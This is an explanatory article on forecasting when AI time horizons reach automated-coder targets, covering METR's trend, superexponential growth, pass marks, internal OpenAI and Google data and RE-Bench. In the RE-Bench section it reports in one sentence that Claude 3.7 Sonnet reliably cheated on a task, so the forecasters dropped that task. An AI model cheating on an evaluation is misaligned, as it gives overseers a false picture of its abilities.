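The table shows when the 80 percent horizon reaches each target if growth stays constant. The first set of dates uses Lifland and Jurkovic's horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubling time of 4.5 months. The second set uses the horizon of about a work-week and the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November 2026. It assumes that the work-week is a 50 percent horizon and that the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long, or eight hours.

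| Target | Who used it | From March 2025 | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | METR (at 50 percent) | 42 months: Sep 2028 | 16 months: Mar 2028 |
| 1.5 work-months | Jurkovic | 45 months: Dec 2028 | 18 months: May 2028 |
| 1 work-year | Kokotajlo, since April 2026 | 58 months: Jan 2030 | 29 months: Apr 2029 |
| 3 work-years | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | 65 months: Aug 2030 | 34 months: Sep 2029 |
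| 10 work-years | Lifland, April 2025 | 73 months: Apr 2031 | 41 months: Apr 2030 |
| 125 work-years | Lifland, December 2025 | 90 months: Sep 2032 | 54 months: May 2031 |
| 1,200 work-years | High end of Lifland's 2025 interval | 104 months: Nov 2033 | 66 months: May 2032 |

The longest target is 14,400 times the shortest, but its extrapolated date is only four to five years later. Jurkovic's and Lifland's 2025 medians differ by a factor of 83, which shifts the date by 29 months with the older inputs and 23 months with the newer ones. METR's own target is reached earlier than the date in the first row because METR asked for only 50 percent reliability. With the November figures, the 50 percent horizon reaches a work-month in June 2027.

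The table assumes constant growth, so its dates aren't the forecasters' own. Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from their time-horizon model, despite their different targets, because the model allowed for accelerating growth. Kokotajlo warned that the target may depend on the growth assumption, because someone who switches from accelerating to constant growth has changed what they take a long horizon to mean. Combining Lifland's 125 years with constant growth could therefore give a later date than anyone with a consistent view would expect.

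### What would a hundred-year task be?

By the logic of Lifland's translation, a requirement of 125 years is a point on METR's scale, extended far past the longest tasks METR has built. An AI that reaches that point should be able to do much shorter projects in the real world. The requirement doesn't imply that AI companies have 125-year programming tasks, and nobody has a collection of them.

Kwa, writing for METR in early 2026, doubted that horizons of months or years have a clear meaning. METR's tasks aren't a sample from a well-defined population, so researchers could reasonably extend the suite in different ways and get quite different trends. The tasks were also self-contained, whereas most jobs that take a person months involve other people. Kwa wrote that a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager,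 or that it can do the whole job without any feedback. METR had no tasks in which an AI goes back and forth with a person, so its data couldn't be used to choose between these meanings.

The two readings describe very different abilities. Someone who meets a manager every week during a three-year project has about 150 chances to learn that the work is going wrong. An AI that gets the same feedback might need a horizon of only a few weeks, while an AI working alone would have to notice every serious mistake itself.

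It is also unclear how to measure the length of a very hard task. METR uses only the times of people who succeed. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, gave the example of tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, but that person can do in an hour. On METR's method, these are one-hour tasks. If an AI succeeds at 30 percent of them, its 50 percent horizon is under an hour, even though it does far better than almost everyone.

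Lifland preferred to imagine a typical person for the job and assume that this person always finishes eventually, if necessary by trying every possible strategy. By this definition, Filan's one-hour task might count as taking years. Lifland noted that in practice METR didn't have tasks that almost everybody failed. But METR's fitted curve puts its testers' success rate at only 22 percent on 16-hour tasks, so the two definitions could differ considerably on tasks that take months.

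In mid-2026, AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. Partly for this reason, it added forecasts based on uplift and revenue. The doubt comes from treating the horizon as a comparison with people. Kokotajlo interprets it to mean that a company is better off using the AI for tasks much shorter than the horizon and hiring a person for tasks much longer. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon.

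METR's definition doesn't lead to the same conclusion, because it measures how often an AI succeeds rather than whether it beats a person. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out in 2025 that an AI could outperform everyone and still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer, as it did for METR's human testers.

Even on Kokotajlo's interpretation, an Automated Coder only has to handle the projects that an AI company has. Those projects have a maximum length, so a finite horizon should be enough in principle. But an AI may not stay near that horizon for long. Lifland thinks that an AI able to do 100-year tasks needs few new skills to do 500-year tasks, because it can already plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, by contrast, takes many separate skills. If that is right, the difference in ability between a target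 of 10 years and one of 125 is small, even though it is 3.6 doublings on METR's scale.

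## Does faster-than-exponential growth make the target matter less?

The target matters less if each doubling takes less time than the one before, because the trend then passes the longer targets quickly and their dates bunch together. With a constant doubling time, the trend reaches Jurkovic's target of 1.5 work-months and the top of Lifland's range, 1,200 work-years, about five years apart. The AI Futures Project gave the faster kind of growth, called superexponential, a 45 percent chance in its April 2025 forecast. A forecaster who assumes it also has to specify how fast the doublings shorten.

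### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Let *D* be the length of the first doubling. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the second takes 0.9*D*, the third 0.81*D*, and so on. The total for *n* doublings is:

> D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10D × (1 − 0.9^n)

If the first doubling takes time *D* and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take *D*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*). For *r* below 1, this total never exceeds *D*/(1 − *r*), however large *n* gets. When each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last (*r* = 0.9), the limit is 10*D*. AI 2027 starts from a 15-minute time horizon at 80 percent reliability in March 2025 and a median doubling time of 4.5 months, so its accelerating trend passes every finite task length within 45 months, by December 2028.

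The table gives the wait in months from March 2025 for three targets.

| Each doubling takes | 1.5 work-months | 10 work-years | 1,200 work-years | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent longer | 56 | 109 | 189 | 133 |
| The same time | 45 | 73 | 104 | 59 |
| 1 percent less | 43 | 68 | 94 | 51 |
| 5 percent less | 36 | 51 | 63 | 27 |
| 8 percent less | 32 | 42 | 48 | 16 |
| 10 percent less | 29 | 37 | 41 | 12 |
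| 15 percent less | 24 | 28 | 29 | 5 |

At a rate of 10 percent, replacing the shortest target with the longest makes the extrapolated date only a year later. Changing the rate from 10 to 5 percent has a larger effect, moving the date for the ten-year target by 14 months.

Faster-than-exponential growth also makes the reliability level matter less. Suppose the 50 percent horizon is five times the 80 percent one. If the doubling time is constant, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds ten months at any target. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it adds a little over four months at a target of 1.5 work-months, two months at ten work-years and one month at 1,200 work-years.

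In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan suggested that once the curve is shooting up to infinity, a target 1,000 times as long adds only a few seconds. Lifland replied that this depends on how strong the acceleration is. Going from ten work-years to a target 1,000 times as long takes 45 months if the doubling time stays constant, 36 months if each doubling is 1 percent shorter than the last, and five months if each is 10 percent shorter.

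### Why expect acceleration at all?

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth rests on the assumption that a horizon measures how an AI compares with people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives on a definite date, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Thomas Kwa of METR called this a good argument, though he had doubts about using it in a forecast.

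By METR's definition, though, such an AI could have a finite horizon. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) addresses this problem. In it, Lifland imagines a company's human coders sped up 100 times. If their performance never varied, they would finish every task within the time allowed, so their horizon would be infinite. If luck plays a part, they could still make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. As long as each attempt has at least a 2 percent chance of success and they can tell when they have succeeded, they succeed more than 80 percent of the time. If they were sped up a million times, a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt would be enough.

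This makes an infinite horizon more plausible, but only if the attempts are independent and the chance of success on each attempt stays above some floor however long the task is. AIs today often fail the same task every time. Lifland still considers a finite horizon possible, though less likely.

The argument also depends on what "length" means. Some people think of it as a measure of intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task. Some tasks would then be too hard for any AI, so an infinite horizon makes little sense. Lifland, like METR, measures length by the time people need to complete a task.

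Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely, and expects the acceleration to start earlier because each doubling requires fewer new skills once tasks are long. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years without any special skill for twenty-year projects. He worked on one stage at a time, and needed particular skills such as programming and raising money, plus general ones such as planning and learning. An AI that has the general skills can use them on a project of any length.

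The critic titotal doubted that doublings get easier as tasks get longer, especially for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. In METR's data, Fithian found that doublings were unusually easy between 2 and 30 minutes and harder after that, so they haven't been getting steadily easier. But Lifland expects substantial acceleration to start at tasks lasting weeks to months, which is longer than nearly all the tasks Fithian analyzed, so the data can't settle the question yet.

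### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model in June 2025. One objection was that the superexponential curve had little support in either theory or data. Another was that it reaches infinity on the same date whatever the AI's present horizon, because the limit D/(1 − r) doesn't contain the horizon.

To see the problem, suppose the horizon in March 2025 had been an absurd 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Reaching the ten-work-year target would then take 36 more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that would delay the target by more than 13 years. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the delay would be eight months.

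The reply accepts the algebra but argues that the doubling time should change with the horizon. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a less capable AI should have a longer doubling time. The whole curve should shift to the right, so that an AI with a 15-minute horizon has the same doubling time whenever it arrives. For example, if the horizon in March 2025 had been 7.5 minutes, the next doubling would have taken five months instead of 4.5, and every subsequent milestone would arrive five months later. With titotal's reading of the formula, the delay at ten work-years is less than one month.

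This answer is reasonable if the AI is less capable than the forecaster thought, but it works less well if METR has only mislabelled the lengths of its tasks. Halving every horizon on the chart doesn't change the measured doubling time, so the forecaster has to decide whether the ease of a doubling depends on the AI's actual capability or on its labelled horizon.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched the past badly. That led to a bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which shortens the doublings even in the case that it calls exponential. The speed-up was supposed to rise from 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the code gave 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date back by nine months. Together with other corrections, many of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, it moved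 Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

The forecasters moved further from titotal on growth itself. They wrote that they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45 percent, and by the time of the AXRP interview Lifland gave it about 90 percent. They did make the acceleration gentler, replacing the original 10 percent, a rough choice with no range around it, with a median of 8 percent in the next model. Lifland chose that median by estimating how hard various doublings would be before looking at what the estimates implied for the curve, and also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted the past. The estimates didn't match the formula well, because they implied less acceleration at short horizons and more at long ones, but Lifland found no better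 formula that was equally simple.

Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as justifiably put the vertical part of the curve in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extrapolate.

### How much the later model depends on it

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor (*r* in the formula above), which applies to effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. When *r* is 1, every doubling of the horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute.

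This matters because growth in the inputs to AI progress may slow. Lifland expects investment, chip production and research staff to grow more slowly within a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then. If growth does slow, doublings get longer in calendar time even at a value of 1, as in the first row of the table, and the target matters more than it does on METR's straight line.

Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that this one parameter could move the projected date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data on the parameter.

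Kokotajlo had tested the same assumption in December 2025. With the other parameters unchanged, a purely exponential trend put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than the accelerating trend did. Using the doubling time of about four months that recent models seemed to show moved the exponential date four years earlier, to 2030. Kwa's latest date is much later than Kokotajlo's, probably in part because Lifland's target was 125 work-years and Kokotajlo's was three.

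Kokotajlo and colleagues revised these forecasts in April 2026. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the target from three work-years to one. The formula gives a rough estimate of how far each change moves the date. If we start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes and each doubling takes 8 percent less time than the last, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 12 months. The lower target brings it forward by another two or three months, compared with about six if the doubling time stayed constant.

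By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project regarded the disagreement over acceleration as a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons, alongside the unclear target.

### Have the doublings been getting shorter?

Doubling times have shortened, but not steadily enough to show whether growth is superexponential. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This drop could be the start of a superexponential curve or a single switch to a faster exponential.

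Kokotajlo leaned towards the second explanation in December 2025. Other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones that nobody expected to be superexponential. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. They couldn't keep expanding it at that pace, so Kokotajlo thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. The slowdown hadn't come by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

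Early results were a poor test of whether growth is faster than exponential. When GPT-5 came out with an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's list of METR's figures called it strong evidence against AI 2027, whose published superexponential line reached four hours by the end of 2025. That line was far too high, but the formula with 10 percent shrinkage and no speed-up from AI research gives about 65 minutes for the end of 2025. For February 2026 it gives 95 minutes, while constant growth gives 82. Opus 4.6, released that month, had an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes, but METR's error bars are much wider than the difference between the two curves.

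By November 2026, 20 months after March 2025, the curves are further apart. The time left until the accelerating curve reaches infinity is always ten times its current doubling time, so with 25 months left, doublings should take 2.5 months. On the constant curve they should still take 4.5 months. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months is about halfway between the two.

If the 80 percent horizon was about eight hours by then, a fifth of a work-week, it had doubled five times since March 2025. A fall in the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3.6 over five doublings means each took 4 or 5 percent less time than the last. This estimate is rough because the 4.5 months was a forecasters' median, the eight hours is an assumption, and METR changed its tasks in between. The table uses this rate of shortening alongside the two original assumptions, starting from eight hours and 3.6 months in November 2026.

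| Target at 80 percent reliability | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 4.5 percent shorter | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | May 2028 | Mar 2028 | Feb 2028 |
| 10 work-years | Apr 2030 | Jul 2029 | Dec 2028 |
| 1,200 work-years | May 2032 | Aug 2030 | Jun 2029 |

Acceleration now hardly matters for Jurkovic's target, because only five doublings remain. It moves the ten-work-year date by 16 months and the 1,200-work-year date by almost three years. The dates of forecasters who choose the longest targets therefore depend most on acceleration, a parameter these forecasters set largely by intuition.

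Better measurements would help, but they are getting harder to make. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time, and that nobody could then tell steady growth from a curve about to go vertical. Kinniment and colleagues were still measuring in November 2026, though they estimated most of the human completion times. Kwa passed on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR systematically misjudges how long its longest tasks take people, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. If the estimates are too high, for example, the newest models' horizons come out too long and progress appears to speed up more than it did.

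## Which tasks count, and who decides that one was done well?

METR measures horizons on software and research tasks that a computer can mostly score, with a pass mark based on human performance. Researchers who picked other tasks, or asked people to judge the results, have found horizons many times longer or shorter. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about a date from an 80 percent success rate without first fixing both the tasks and the pass mark.

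### Raising the pass mark

The effect of the pass mark is easiest to see when people grade the same work on a scale. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 such grades for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The figures here are from the July revision of the study, which was first released in April.

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time, and collected about 12,000 written examples of 6,648 of these tasks. Five of 41 models answered each example. People who had done that kind of work estimated how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably judge it. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's,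 and a 9 means it is better.

The last column of the table follows from the success curves that the researchers fitted to all the models together.

| Required rating | Average success rate | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 60% | About 100 hours |
| 8 or more | 49.7% | About 2.6 hours |
| 9 | 27% | Under a second |

Every row uses the same answers and raters. Requiring average work instead of barely adequate work cuts the horizon by a factor of almost 40, or more than five doublings. The figure in the last row has no practical meaning, because the models fell short of 50 percent on tasks of every length in the survey.

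The horizon moves so far because the curves relating success rate to task length are nearly flat. Starting from a 60 percent success rate, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep. On a flat curve, a small change in the standard or a stricter reliability level moves the horizon a long way. In the second quarter of 2024, frontier models already succeeded 60 percent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, but their 80 percent horizon had still not passed about five minutes by the third quarter of 2025.

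The dates move less than the horizons because a flat curve of success rate against task length also makes the horizon double quickly. At a required rating of 7, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's current 3.6 months. Mertens and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because a slight rise in a nearly flat curve can double the horizon in very little time while AI automates hardly any more work. They prefer to track the success rate on tasks of a given length, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, going from 50 to 80 percent takes nearly four years. On METR's tasks, it takes eight months, given a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons and a 3.6-month doubling time.

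If progress continues at the same rate, the researchers expect these success rates by 2030, with the lower figure in each range for the longest tasks:

| Required rating | Projected success rate by 2030 | Delay in reaching the top row's rate, longest tasks | Delay, shortest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 88–97% | – | – |
| 8 or more | 85–96% | About 8 months | About 9 months |
| 9 | 78–91% | About 18 months | About 29 months |

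The delays are rough conversions based on the rate of improvement at each rating. The share of excellent answers is growing faster than the share of adequate ones, which shortens the delays. The researchers call their projection an upper bound because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the recent pace.

It isn't clear why these curves are so much flatter than METR's. Mertens and colleagues tested three possible explanations. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which AIs almost always pass, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten a curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. Combining many models in one curve could flatten it too, but nearly all the individual models' curves were no steeper, and the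 few that were steeper were still much flatter than METR's. The researchers suspect that the kind of work matters more, since METR's tasks tend to have one right answer.

Every task also had to fit into a single prompt that supplied all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Some jobs that take a person a week probably lose most of their difficulty under these conditions. The raters judged each text without using it, so they could have missed faults that a failed test or an angry customer would reveal. If they missed more faults in longer tasks, the curve would look flatter than it should.

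How steeply success falls with task length also varies between occupations. In half of the 22 occupational groups, the researchers couldn't detect any fall. Legal work was one of these, with a success rate of 49.8 percent. A time horizon is of little use for legal work, because a gain of one percentage point could take the 50 percent horizon from almost nothing to longer than any task in the survey.

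### Software that an AI can test for itself

AIs have much longer horizons on some software tasks than on METR's suite. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He expected the 90 percent horizon on the same tasks to be far shorter, more like hours or days, and very sensitive to which tasks are included.

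A 50 percent horizon of two work-years and a 90 percent horizon of one 40-hour week would differ by a factor of 100, which is an unusually wide gap. METR's success curve, with a slope of 0.86, would give a factor of only 13. If horizons double every 3.6 months, requiring 90 percent success instead of 50 percent would delay the milestone by two years with the wider gap, compared with 13 months with METR's curve.

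Greenblatt attributes the long 50 percent horizons to an AI's ability to write its own tests and keep improving its work until the work passes. A bad decision wastes time, but a later test usually exposes it. AI companies can also train models on this kind of work, because a computer can score it. On other tasks, the company can check the result during training, but the AI can't easily check it while working. Greenblatt thinks AIs perform much worse on these tasks than on those they can test themselves, and that the further drop to work nobody can easily check is smaller.

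Greenblatt had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. By March 2026 the factor seemed to be around 20, and Greenblatt thought it could be well over 100. At the current doubling time, a factor of 20 brings any target forward by about 16 months. But with METR's 50 percent horizon at about a work-week in November, a factor of 20 gives a horizon of only about five work-months on easily checked tasks, and a factor of 100 gives about two work-years. The forecast therefore probably needs a factor near the top of Greenblatt's range.

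Greenblatt's own trials also show how much the result depends on the pass mark. Greenblatt gave AIs two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years. The AIs did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, and in one case roughly matched a commercial product in some respects. But the code was poor, and the software had bugs and lacked features. Both projects would be failures if the AIs had to deliver a finished product, but the AIs would get credit for months of work if useful partial progress counted.

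The same setup made between a few days' and just over a week's progress on an AI research problem where good ideas mattered more. Greenblatt thinks most research at AI companies is closer to this, because it needs either expensive experiments or good judgment. Using the horizon for easily checked software to forecast when AI research will be automated would therefore give a date that is too early.

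### Screens, coffee and judgment

AIs do much worse on some other kinds of work. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in early 2026 that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Poor perception was one reason. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a milestone that requires working on screen comes 19 to 24 months later than the same milestone for software. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Kwa put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes.

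Even within software, a task's length isn't always a good guide to its difficulty. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa didn't know why it failed to predict success.

Benchmarks also tend to favour work that AIs are good at. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks. To make a gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for training. Kwa called this hard.

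In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks without a simple test of success. According to Newsroom America, they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, wasn't surprised by the results and welcomed the more creative tests.

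If no attempt succeeds, there is no horizon to extrapolate, so a forecaster needs some other reason to expect success by a particular date. The growth rate may also differ. Redwood Research's Greenblatt thinks that, outside the subjects companies train on heavily, judgment improves mainly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and guessed that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. At that pace, the 3.6-month doubling time would become seven to 11 months for work that depends on judgment. The dates for such work would then fall further behind with every doubling, so a single conversion factor couldn't account for the delay.

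### Real research at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can avoid some of the problems with benchmarks by looking at the work their own researchers give to AI agents. In September, OpenAI explained how it does this in the first of two reports called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. It sorts tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need.

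In that report, a task could count as successful even if a person had helped. Over the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, though people may direct it.

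The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, gives success rates without human intervention. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows come from drawing a METR-style success curve through each month's two points, assuming that tasks in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, respectively.

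| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. But the 80 percent figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would have been 24 minutes.

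The set of tasks also changes over time. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't measure only improvements in the agents. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, which would hide progress. They may also learn which jobs it does well and stop giving it the others, which would exaggerate progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every AI in a comparison the same tasks.

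The average also hides large differences between jobs. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company could be close to 80 percent reliability on the first job and years away on the second. If its staff gave the agents more monitoring work, the overall success rate would rise even if the agents didn't improve.

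In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the companies' figures discredit forecasts that extend METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80 percent horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the METR-style horizons that benchmarks would predict. Naam derived the predicted horizons from matching models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines an AI's results on many benchmarks into one score. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

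Naam also estimated that the best model available from any company on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and nine minutes. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

If internal and benchmark horizons grow at the same rate, each of these ratios shifts the milestone date by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and a factor of 41 adds only another month. Many forecasters already allow for a similar gap. Lifland's median conversion from real work to benchmark tasks, for example, was a factor of 20.

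Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon reaches a 167-hour work-month in mid-2029 if it doubles every 3.6 months, but in about 2041 at the pace implied by the March and October figures. These dates show how much the extrapolation depends on whether Naam is right about growth, though 2041 isn't a sensible forecast because it relies on a three-minute difference between two uncertain estimates.

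The gap seems to be growing mainly at 80 percent reliability. In early 2026, the best model METR measured had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, about 14 times the 51 minutes implied by OpenAI's March figures. In November, the ratio was about 18, comparing a work-week with the October figure. At 80 percent, the ratio rose from between five and six to almost 30, assuming that METR's 80 percent horizon had reached eight hours. The comparison is loose because it sets one company's work against the best model from any company. Still, it supports Naam's claim much less at 50 percent reliability than at 80 percent.

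In early 2026, Redwood Research's Greenblatt had estimated a much smaller gap, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite and the difference not growing quickly. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as success. In OpenAI's November figures, a task counts as unsuccessful if a researcher had to step in at all, even for a small correction, and METR's suite has no equivalent of a researcher who changes the instructions halfway through.

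In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong index. ECI measures performance on many benchmarks, and converting a score into a task length adds more error, especially since in May METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A twofold error in the conversion would change the 18-month delay by 3.6 months, so only a much larger error would eliminate it. But if the conversion gets less accurate at higher scores, the delay could appear to grow.

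Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case figures from those two companies are weak evidence about the frontier. This is a bigger problem for the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, than for the ratios of 33 and 41, which use matching models. Naam has little Anthropic data and criticises the company for not publishing as much as OpenAI.

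The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, is harder to dismiss. Researchers often try things that don't work, and an agent can't fix a bug that isn't there or get a good result from a bad idea. When METR has successful human attempts at a task, it uses them to set the task's length, so at least those tasks are known to be possible.

If a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, agents would have succeeded on about 58 percent of the feasible shorter tasks and 44 percent of the feasible longer ones. The implied 80 percent horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44, removing about five months of the delay. Impossible tasks could also explain some of the slow growth. An AI would have to complete every feasible task to reach 80 percent if a fifth were impossible, and could never reach it if more were.

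## What if the target is a score, a speed-up or revenue?

Some forecasters extrapolate a benchmark score, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, or an AI company's revenue instead of a time horizon. They still have to choose a target level, but the choice affects the date differently for each measure.

### Scores with a ceiling

A time horizon can keep doubling, but a test score can't pass 100 percent. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. If the curve is logistic, this ratio doubles at regular intervals:

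> score ÷ (ceiling − score)

The ratio is 1 at half the ceiling, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. Going from 50 to 90 percent therefore takes 3.2 doublings, and going from 90 to 99 percent takes 3.5. If the first 40 points take a year, the next nine take 13 months. Raising the pass level from 90 to 99 percent therefore more than doubles the forecast wait from a starting score of 50 percent.

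The highest achievable score is often below 100 percent because some questions are faulty. If it is 95 percent, going from 50 to 90 percent takes four doublings instead of 3.2, and no model can reach 99 percent.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning they no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. If the milestone lies beyond the point where a benchmark saturates, the forecaster has to estimate the remaining distance some other way.

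### The RE-Bench forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic faced this problem in the second of their two methods for AI 2027, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. They used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

RE-Bench scores are continuous. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result in early 2025 was about 0.6, from a setup that made several attempts and kept the highest score. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which is higher than about 95 percent of human attempts achieved. They fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and got a saturation date in 2026.

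They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves this date by about half a year, because the ratio above depends on the ceiling. At a score of 1.5, the ratio is 3 with a ceiling of 2.0, 6 with a ceiling of 1.75, and 2 with a ceiling of 2.25. If the ratio keeps growing at the same rate from a score of 0.6, lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.75 makes the wait 25 percent longer, and raising it to 2.25 makes the wait 12 percent shorter. The RE-Bench paper's estimates of the highest possible scores average about 1.67, and using that as the ceiling would make the wait about 40 percent longer than with 2.0.

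The forecasters then estimated how long it would take to get from saturation to a superhuman coder. The table adds up their medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Step after saturation | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks on tidy projects | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Messier, real-world projects | 11 | 18 | 48 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6 | 7 | 14 |
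| Total | 33 | 43 | 75 |

The calendar time would be shorter, because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research along the way. Still, the totals differ by 42 months, so their guesses about work that RE-Bench doesn't measure matter far more than the benchmark's ceiling.

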